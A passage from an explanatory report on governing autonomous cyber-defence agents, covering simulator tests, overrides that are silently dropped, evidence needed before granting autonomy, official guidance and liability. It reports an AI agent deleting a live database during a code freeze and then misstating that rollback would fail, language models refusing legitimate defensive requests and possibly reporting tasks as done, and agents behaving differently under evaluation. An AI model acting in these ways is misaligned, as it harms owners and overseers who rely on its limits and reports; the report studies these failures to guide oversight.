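
An owner can reduce the danger by marking the points where a plan can safely stop and preparing a way to reach the nearest one from any step. Kang and colleagues require a written order of recovery for each response, and a documented fallback for high-impact actions that staff cannot fully reverse. Ordinary code outside the agent should store these instructions and carry them out after a halt. If the agent decided when it was safe to stop, a misled agent could continue the action the analyst was trying to prevent.

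Prepared instructions work best for responses that engineers have written in advance. When an agent invents a sequence of commands, nobody may have worked out where the sequence can safely stop. The analyst then has to reconstruct the system's state from the logs while customers wait and an intruder may still be active. The enforcement point could require the agent to submit a tested way to undo each step before it begins, but that would take time, and the undo might fail if the intruder changed the system in the meantime.

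## What do tests and real incidents show?

The more often defence agents go wrong, the more their owners need overrides and recovery plans. Most of the evidence on how often they go wrong comes from simulators, because researchers cannot train an agent against live intrusions on a working network, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) explain in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*.

### The CAGE challenges

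The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which researchers submit agents to defend a network in a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges used one agent to defend a small company network, and the third used several agents to protect a network of drones. The fourth, CAGE 4, has five defence agents, a larger company network and simulated staff.

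Early scores looked excellent, but they were averages, which can hide rare disasters. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the winning entry, which was tested over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps against each attacker. The defender lost 10 points for every step in which the operational server was compromised, yet its average loss never exceeded 8.09 points. The paper concludes that, on average, the attacker never compromised the server. But if an attacker held the server for 40 steps in one episode out of 100, the average loss would rise by only 4 points.

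The simulator also had faults. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several defensive actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended, only some exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and the defender's observations sometimes missed an attack. So the second of the five assumptions, that engineers can model each action's effects, failed even in a simulator whose developers had written every effect themselves.

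In CAGE 4, the defending team loses points when simulated staff cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Rice and colleagues reran the two teams of agents whose code is public. KEEP lost 191 points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost 131, close to their published scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, so two identical copies could differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 scenarios, more than the 4.65 points that separated first and second place in the competition.

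The choice of attacker mattered far more. When the researchers changed the scripted attacker so that it did damage sooner and kept returning to machines it already controlled, both teams lost about six times as much. Results also varied with retraining. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training program, differing only in their random seeds, produced average losses from 190 to 317 points, so an owner who retrains an agent after testing it needs to test it again.

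### Overrides that disappeared

Rice and colleagues also found that an override can fail unnoticed. Actions in CAGE 4 take time, and restoring a machine from a clean copy takes five steps. The researchers added a scripted supervisor that had accurate information about which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the agents to restore them. If an agent was still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discarded the order without an error message but still deducted a point from the team's score.

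Against the more damaging attacker, only 60.5 percent of the supervisor's orders to KEEP's agents took effect, and only 35.8 percent of its orders to H-MARL's agents. When the supervisor waited until an agent was idle before sending it an order, about 99 percent of orders took effect, and the average loss was 173 points lower for KEEP and 316 points lower for H-MARL. The researchers' software sent orders to busy agents for its first month, so they wrongly concluded that H-MARL was much harder to direct than KEEP.

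The fifth assumption, that a human can take over in time, failed here. The experiment used a program as the supervisor, so it did not measure how well people would do. But software on a real network could lose a person's order in the same way, so it should confirm that each override has taken effect.

### Language models in the simulator

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models in CAGE 4. A team of five agents built on GPT-4o mini lost 2,547 points on average across several attackers, while a team trained with KEEP's method lost 493. Each test had only two episodes, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The language-model team also took 104 times as long, though still only about one second per decision.

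The comparison favours reinforcement learning. The KEEP agents had trained on the simulator's scoring system, whereas the researchers deliberately did not tell the language models how the scoring worked or that the network was simulated. The language models' instructions also warned that restoring a machine could disrupt users, which may be why the language-model agent the researchers examined most closely avoided doing so. Against an attacker that focused on critical services, the language-model team scored worse than no defence at all, though Castro and colleagues doubt that the score reflected security properly in that case. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

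The agents sometimes misread which other agent had sent a warning. Before the researchers defined the action "Remove", which ends malicious programs, one model took it to mean disconnecting the machine. The first assumption still held, because the action was on the list, but the fourth, that code applies the policy as written, failed because the model misunderstood what the programmers meant by the name.

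### What the simulators leave out

Du and Kiekintveld (2026) point out in *FOE-Dreamer* that simulators leave out login delays, actions that only partly succeed, dependencies between services, and ordinary traffic patterns. They cite the original CybORG report, in which agents trained in the simulator succeeded only 66 percent of the time on a matching emulated network.

For an owner, the most serious omission is the harm done by disrupting real users. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained without simulated users may learn defences that stop attacks but significantly disrupt normal traffic. CAGE 4 includes simulated users and counts the work they lose, but its separate penalty for restoring a machine is always one point. By one measure Rice and colleagues used, only 45.6 percent of KEEP's restorations were correct. Mistaken restorations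 are tolerable at one point each, but they could be very expensive if the machines ran a company's payments.

### Real software and simulated staff

Emulated networks are closer to live systems because they run real software. Du and Kiekintveld trained an agent directly on an emulated network of eight machines, where it chose an action every five seconds. Programs imitating staff produced traces much like an intruder's. For example, an administrator's routine health check looked the same as an attacker's port scan. After three days of training, the agent's losses were about half those of two standard reinforcement-learning methods. The test used two scripted attackers, and the researchers stress that this was not a production network.

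*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* provides the clearest measurements of disruption. The researchers attacked a network of 37 virtual machines in 134 two-hour episodes. A defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It incurred penalties for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine it made unavailable itself, at rates that depended on the machine's importance.

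The "guided" attacker took the fastest route to a payroll machine, while the "exploratory" attacker roamed more widely. The table gives average costs while simulated staff were at work. The fixed rule acted against every machine that showed signs of attack. Five people who had experience analysing logs also tried the task, using the same two commands.

| Defender | Total cost, guided attacker | Of which disruption | Total cost, exploratory attacker | Of which disruption |
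|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Learned agent | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Learned agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

Against the guided attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm, counting both attack damage and disruption, than any automated defence. The first learned agent halved the damage from the attack, but caused eight times as much disruption as the damage it prevented, mainly because of false alarms. With simulated staff present, each possible sign of attack had a 3.3 percent chance of appearing falsely at each time step. The second agent had trained with a rate of 1 percent, which made it more willing to wait, and it caused less than half as much disruption as the first.

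The people did much better than the agents because they recognised false alarms, although only two or three people faced each attacker. The results also depend on the weights, which put a high value on keeping machines available. A company more worried about stolen data might prefer the first learned agent.

None of the five assumptions failed in these tests. The fixed rule had two listed commands, its code followed the rule exactly, and the false alarms came from ordinary work rather than deception. Against the guided attacker, the rule still led to more than three times the losses of doing nothing. The assumptions help an owner keep a defender within its limits, but a defender within those limits can still respond too readily.

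### Correct commands in the wrong place

Language-model agents have also caused disruption on emulated networks. In the COHORT experiments, Frydman and colleagues found that 12 percent of the changes made by the full team of agents broke the connection to the local network or the internet. The figure was 5.7 percent when the team could not revise its work in response to a critic agent. The criticism led to more aggressive changes, which stopped more attacks but broke more connections.

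Many other changes did nothing useful. Restrictions on individual machines, such as removing permission to run a program, succeeded in 63.3 percent of 341 attempts, but traffic filters on network devices succeeded in only 5.8 percent of 139. The filters often had correct syntax but were on the wrong device or came after a rule that had already allowed the traffic.

The second assumption failed here because the agents did not correctly predict what their commands would do. An enforcement point that checks only whether a firewall rule is permitted would have accepted many of these filters. The owner might then have believed the attack was contained while it was still under way.

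### Language models running an online shop

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* (2024), by a team led by Microsoft, tested whether language models could fulfil IBM's original plan. The team used Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop made up of many small services, and gave individual services their own GPT-4 Turbo agents. A manager agent could divide larger tasks among these agents. The agents wrote and ran their own maintenance commands, so the first assumption, that every action is a listed operation, did not hold.

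The researchers defined five levels of autonomy. They tested the top three by breaking a service, overloading its processor or gradually increasing its traffic, repeating each fault three times.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Success, single-service agent | Success, manager agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a simple instruction | 100% | Not tested |
| 2 | Plan several steps towards a stated result | 87% | 58% |
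| 3 | Detect that something is wrong | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | Find the cause | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | Fix the problem | 25% | 42% |

The researchers concluded that the single-service agents had reached level 3. That conclusion is generous for anyone considering unattended use, since the agents missed about a quarter of the problems. The numbers are also small, and GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date.

In one failure, an agent doing ordinary maintenance had to bring a service's processor use below 30 percent of its limit. It reduced both the processor time reserved for the service and the maximum the service could use, which stopped the service from running. The second assumption failed because the agent had not foreseen the effect of its own change.

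The study left out self-protection, so it did not test how the agents would cope with an attacker. Pasquini and colleagues later found that planted remedies misled agents doing similar repair work. A high success rate at fixing accidental faults would therefore not be enough to justify using the same agent against intruders.

### Agents that refuse to help

An agent can also fail by doing nothing. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, but in 12.2 percent of cases the models refused or gave an answer too vague to act on.

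Refusals were most common for some of the most important tasks. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests to harden a system, 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware and 18.9 percent of requests about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. They also refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" more often than other requests (30.5 percent compared with 11.2 percent).

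Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The model refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that did not. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous. But when the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the statements themselves probably caused some refusals. This complicates setting up a defence agent, whose instructions would normally explain that it has permission to defend the network.

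The three models dated from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may do better, but the rejected requests in the PocketAgents experiments of 2026 show that the problem persists.

A student who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent may instead fail silently and report the task as complete. At the study's refusal rates, an agent that had to analyse a piece of malware and then harden the infected machine would get through both steps without a refusal only 37 percent of the time, assuming that refusals are independent.

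Limits on actions cannot prevent an agent from refusing to act, because an enforcement point can only check what the agent proposes. An agent that refuses breaks no prohibition, uses none of its budget and stays inside its operating domain while the intruder carries on. Loosening the limits would not help either, because the refusal comes from the model's training. A rule engine would have carried out the same duty, so the fourth assumption has failed.

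The owner therefore needs something outside the agent to detect when the agent has not acted. For example, ordinary code could start a timer at each serious alert. If 60 seconds pass and the agent has neither acted nor given a reason for waiting, the code could slow the suspicious traffic and call an analyst.

### Learned agents against real intruders

Very little public data exists on the use of learned agents to contain real intrusions. Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. Companies already let software isolate or wipe machines without asking a person, but the examples they describe follow playbooks.

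Their statement does not cover language-model agents. Some companies may already be using these agents for containment, but the experiments with language models described above used simulators, emulated networks, a demonstration shop or written requests, so they do not measure how often the agents succeed against real intruders.

Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) describes a three-year programme, funded by the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, that trained defence agents with reinforcement learning. The company, which led the research, reports a "world-first demonstration" on a representative military industrial control system but gives no figures for how well the agents performed. There are no published figures for how often such an agent wrongly isolates a machine on a working network.

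### The CrowdStrike outage

Incidents involving other kinds of software provide some indirect evidence. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its software on Windows machines a routine update, which was part of a new feature for detecting attacks. The update crashed the machines, and The Hacker News (2024) put the number affected in the millions.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that a validator checked the update on the assumption that the software on each machine would supply 21 inputs, when the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier updates to the same feature had worked, and CrowdStrike had no test for the kind of rule that used the 21st input.

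No learned agent was involved in the CrowdStrike incident. The second assumption failed because CrowdStrike's description of its own software was wrong, which made its prediction of the update's effects wrong too. The fifth did not prevent the damage, since people could repair machines only after they had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many machines were working again within hours, but that it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of its Windows sensors to be back online.

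The same thing could happen to an enforcement point. If it checks an agent's commands against an outdated description of a firewall, it may approve a command that the real firewall handles differently. An owner can reduce this risk by testing the check and the firewall together after every change to either.

### The deleted database

A year later, an AI agent on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code, deleted a company's live database. Jason Lemkin, an expert on the software business, discovered the deletion on the ninth day of building an application with the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, it happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing.

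The fourth assumption failed because the freeze was only a stated limit, and the agent still had the access needed to break it. A defence agent could likewise break a ban on isolating servers during a migration if the ban existed only in its instructions.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Someone who trusted the agent might have given up. This is another reason to keep recovery instructions outside the agent and to let staff check independently whether a backup works.

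Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback systems and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases matters most for limiting the agent's authority, because it can protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. Replit's agent was not defending a network, and one incident cannot show how often such deletions happen.

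In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that its models had taken unintended actions, another sign that the fourth assumption is unsafe for learned agents.

### Outages and hurried patches

Outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of changing live systems quickly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government said it had no indication that the latest outages were linked or caused by criminals.

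AI may have contributed indirectly to some disruptions of this kind. As AI tools find more vulnerabilities, organisations hurry to patch them before attackers exploit them, and a hurried patch can break something else. When it does, the second assumption has failed, because somebody has changed a system without correctly predicting the result. The report does not attribute any of the outages to a learned agent, and it gives too little detail to show which assumption failed in each.

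An owner who lets a defence agent install patches faces the same problem at greater speed. The agent could patch a few machines first and continue only if they still work, which would limit the damage from a bad patch. But the remaining machines would stay vulnerable in the meantime.

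## Who grants authority, on what evidence, and who answers for it?

Tests give an owner some idea of how defence agents fail, but somebody still has to decide how much authority to give a particular agent on a particular network. IBM expected companies to hand over control in five stages, which Ganek and Corbi called basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic.

| Level | What the software does | What people do | One measure of success |
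|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Little beyond its ordinary work | Set up, monitor and replace each element | Time to fix problems |
| Managed | Gathers data onto fewer consoles | Analyse the data and act | System availability |
| Predictive | Recommends actions | Approve and start the actions | Service agreements met |
| Adaptive | Takes actions itself | Manage performance against service agreements | Response time |
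| Autonomic | Runs under business policies | Set and change the objectives | Business success |

Ganek and Corbi expected companies to move to the adaptive level, where the system first has authority to act, as the technology improved and as people became "more comfortable with the advice" it gave. Comfort is weak evidence of safety, and none of IBM's measures counts harmful actions. These weaknesses mattered less when an engineer could read an autonomic manager's rules in advance, but the owner of a learned agent has to rely much more on the agent's record.

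The predictive level can produce such a record, since each proposal that staff reject is a mistake the agent would have made alone. An owner can also run the agent in shadow mode, where it makes decisions about live events but nobody carries them out. Both methods can make the agent look more reliable than it is, because tired reviewers approve bad proposals and shadow mode cannot show which services an isolation would have broken.

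### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without a harmful action, meaning one that does damage its owner had not agreed to risk, such as stopping all payments. If the true probability of harm in each trial is *p*, the probability of a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

An agent that does harm in 1 of every 100 trials on average still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without harm. At 95 percent confidence, a clean record of that length therefore rules out only harm rates above about 1 percent, or 10 harmful actions per 1,000. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

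| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful actions at that rate, with 200 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. One harmful action in those trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 actions came from 30 incidents, and the ten actions in each tended to go right or wrong together, the record would be worth about 30 trials. Selective reporting can also mislead. If a vendor tests 20 agents that each have a 1 percent error rate, on average one will pass, and the vendor may advertise only that one.

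Drastic actions need the most evidence, but they are taken so rarely that little accumulates. If a harmful revocation of every account does 100 times as much damage as a harmful isolation of one host, the rate of harmful revocations must be 100 times lower to keep the expected damage per action the same. Showing that would take 30,000 clean trials instead of 300, and a company may go years without needing to revoke every account. Simulated drills can add trials, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator. This is a strong reason to keep human approval for such actions, however well the agent isolates single hosts.

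An agent that never acts would pass a test that measures only the harm it causes. Kott (2023) writes in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* that the risk of harming a friendly computer must be balanced against the losses from not acting. An owner therefore needs a second measure, such as the share of real intrusions that the agent contains in time.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe two further problems that language models add. Agents may behave differently during evaluation, so a test may not predict what they do in service. They may also respond differently to identical prompts. Testers can repeat each case to look for rare bad choices, but 300 runs of one case reveal little about others.

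### Evidence that goes out of date

A clean record is useful only if future cases resemble the tested ones and the agent hasn't changed, as it does when its model is updated. An agent that takes ten containment actions a day needs a month to build up a record of 300, so a developer that updates the model monthly would change the agent just as its record became long enough to use. The owner could keep the old version, if the developer allows this, or replay past incidents through the new one. A replay can catch new mistakes only on familiar incidents.

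Changes to the network cause similar problems. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) examined defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Developers had often tailored them so closely to one scenario that they struggled when the simulated network changed slightly or the attacker used different tactics. It was also unclear how to give an agent another device to defend, because the shape of its neural network fixed the number of devices before training began. A language model can read a description of a new device, but its record on the old network may still be a poor predictor of how it will perform on the changed one.

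Attackers change too, some in response to the defence. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, a poster on British defence research, warns against agents that overfit to the attackers they trained against. Military adversaries are more likely to have the resources for novel attacks, and an agent deployed in the field may have little opportunity to retrain. An attacker can also look for the agent's weak points. If one situation in 100 leads the agent to do harm, an attacker who learns to create that situation may cause harm in nearly every attack that uses it.

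A change to a written policy is much easier to review than a model update. If an engineer raises the hourly cap on isolations from 5 to 10 percent of a 2,000-host network, a colleague can read the change and work out that the agent may now isolate 200 hosts an hour instead of 100. Nobody can read a model update and work out what the agent will do differently. The new cap still needs testing, because reading it does not show how taking 200 hosts offline would affect the business. But a cap that an enforcement point applies stays in force after the model changes, while the agent's track record may no longer apply. An owner should therefore rely on enforced limits for the worst cases and use the track record to decide how much freedom to allow the agent within those limits.

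### What the official guidance requires

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies in May 2026, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude most containment on production systems. It also recommends phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually increases an agent's access and autonomy, uses continuous evaluation to decide when to go further, and withdraws autonomy after failures. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

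This resembles IBM's staged approach, except that authority depends on evaluation rather than comfort. But the agencies have little confidence in current evaluations. They warn that results can change with minor differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until the methods improve, they recommend planning for unexpected behaviour and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice is sensible, but an owner can't use it to judge when an agent should move to the next level.

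Britain's NCSC, one of the six agencies, has also published its own advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that organisations should decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent unready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

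The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs. They should give each agent its own identity, name the people responsible for its operation and be able to halt it immediately. They should also regularly reassess whether its autonomy still suits their risk tolerance. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

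Developers of defence agents already seem cautious about autonomy. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive systems it covered could execute actions autonomously to some degree, compared with 85.7 percent of the defensive ones. The defensive systems were mostly limited to lower-risk work, such as sorting alerts or applying predefined fixes. The survey attributes the gap partly to differences in acceptable risk, so better models alone may not close it.

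Lohn and colleagues came closest to asking for a measurable standard. They interviewed 23 experts and recommended policy guidance with initial targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness. The targets would depend on the risk of the decisions the agent could make, and might also vary with the threat, as American military alert levels do. At the time, companies decided how much autonomy to give their products, and commercial secrecy made their reasoning hard to examine.

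The report left the targets for later work but listed qualities to test, including whether people can redirect or stop the agent, whether its logs allow an audit, and whether it works outside its training environment. A later study by the same institute with the NCSC concerns language models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Contribute to Research on AI and Autonomous Cyber Defence System* (2025) invited participants to help examine questions including whether existing security documentation can make such defences more reliable and easier to interpret.

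### A named owner and an expiry date

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) provides a table that a security team could fill in today, with a row for each workflow in which an AI system's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Its five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars, range from a person doing all the work to an agent acting alone with audits afterwards. The owner sets the level separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may destroy a legitimate message.

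An invented row for network defence might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Contain suspected ransomware on staff laptops |
| Autonomy | Read logs and isolate laptops alone; disable accounts only with approval |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | The analyst on duty can reconnect any laptop |
| Residual risk | Staff lose work; the enforcement point allows at most 20 isolated laptops at once |
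| Reevaluation trigger | A new model version, two harmful isolations in three months, or 31 March 2027 |

The expiry date means someone must review the evidence even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. In an article for SANS, Zeltser explains that a significant change to the model also reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous version.

Zeltser suggests withdrawing autonomy from the phishing agent if, for example, it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. Suppose the agent removes 1,000 messages a quarter and its owner accepts one mistake per 1,000. An agent that met that standard exactly would make two or more mistakes in about 26 percent of quarters by chance. If its error rate doubled, it would still make fewer than two mistakes in about 41 percent of quarters, so the trigger would miss the change. Reaching the trigger is therefore a good reason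 to investigate, but it does not prove that the agent has become worse.

The matrix also depends on enforcement, as Zeltser acknowledges. In Barbieri and colleagues' system, ordinary code blocks any action that an agent's manifest does not list, so a manifest could hold the technical part of the row. If the manifest also included the expiry date, the code could block every request after 31 March until the accountable person renewed the grant.

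Many organisations have not reached this stage. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41 percent of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39 percent used it informally with no policy.

### Working out who was responsible

Naming one accountable person settles who has to explain a failure, but several organisations may have contributed to it. The six agencies describe how agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out actions can together produce an error that nobody can trace to one component. Kang and colleagues, who devised SecODD, propose a record for each participant *x*:

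RADE(*x*) = ⟨*r*, *A*, *D*, *E*⟩

The four entries are the participant's role, authority, duty and evidence. The table simplifies their examples.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the agent | Suspend the agent | Declare its operating domain; rehearse overrides and rollback | Approval logs and records of drills |
| Security vendor | Issue safety updates; withdraw playbooks | Test the agent's limits; disclose known weaknesses | Test reports and version records |
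| Outside monitoring company | Hold back actions that await approval | Monitor within agreed times; preserve data | Logs of escalated cases |

In the migration case, Kang and colleagues hold the organisation partly responsible for the failure because it had not passed its change schedule to the agent. They also fault the supplier for the agent's sensitivity to changes in its data, and the infrastructure provider for how logs were delivered. The finding about logs is odd, because the case passes their check for complete evidence.

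They combine this record with seven conditions for due care, meaning the precautions that a responsible organisation should take:

1. The organisation has declared the operating domain and the forbidden actions, with a version number.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system and examined it in shadow mode.
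4. Logs that reveal tampering record the agent's inputs, software versions, commands and overrides.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. Several override channels work, and staff rehearse overrides and rollback on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The third and fifth conditions can conflict. An urgent update may replace the version that the independent testers examined, so the owner must choose between running an untested version and delaying a safety fix. Returning the agent to an advisory role until testers have checked the update would avoid both, but would slow the response to intruders.

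Kang and colleagues also give a formula for how strongly an incident points to the organisation using the agent:

*L* = α · [outside domain] + β(1 − *P*<sub>int</sub>) + γ · [condition broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is not. *P*<sub>int</sub> is the probability of a timely override, and α, β and γ are weights that policymakers would choose. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a 95 percent probability of a timely override, the migration case scores 0.515, almost all of it from acting outside the domain.

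In the account-revocation case, the agent asked for help only after it had acted. If this means the override probability was zero, the score is 0.8. The score rises to 1 if the lack of human approval also breaks the second condition, so the formula may count one failure twice. Kang and colleagues do not intend *L* as a measure of damages, and they say the weights still need calibrating on data from working security centres.

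### What the law says

Kang and colleagues call their seven conditions a "safe harbor", which in law usually means protection from liability for anyone who meets certain conditions, but they make clear that theirs offers no automatic immunity. SecODD and Zeltser's matrix are proposals, and an organisation that follows either could still have to pay for the harm its agent does.

Existing law was not written for these agents. South Korea's AI act took effect on 22 January 2026, but Kang and colleagues report that Korean rules and guidance do not yet specify operating domains or evidence of due care for high-impact defence agents. Lohn and colleagues expected agents to cause damage by overreacting to imagined threats, and thought it could be unclear who was at fault or how to assess the loss. They added that similar questions already arise with ordinary security vendors and testers, and saw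 no need for immediate regulation.

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury or damage to private property. A shop that lost a day's sales because a vendor's agent isolated its server would need another basis for a claim, such as its contract with the vendor.

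In the migration case, customers would probably turn first to the company running the service, which might then try to recover its losses from the vendor. The six agencies recommend that organisations define legal accountability in their policies. An internal policy can settle which manager answers for the agent, but it cannot remove the rights of customers who never agreed to it. Detailed logs would help either side establish what happened, including whether the company ignored a warning.

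The legal risk increases if the agent acts outside its owner's network. In many countries, a private company may protect its own systems but may not break into an attacker's. The machine behind an attack may also belong to another victim, such as a hospital whose server the intruder has taken over. If that machine is abroad, more than one country's law may apply. Yazdinejad and colleagues include cross-border coordination among their four principles for governing defence agents. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) examines the rules on self-defence, intervention and sovereignty for agents that states use. A company can avoid most of these questions by having its enforcement point refuse any command that would change a machine outside its network.
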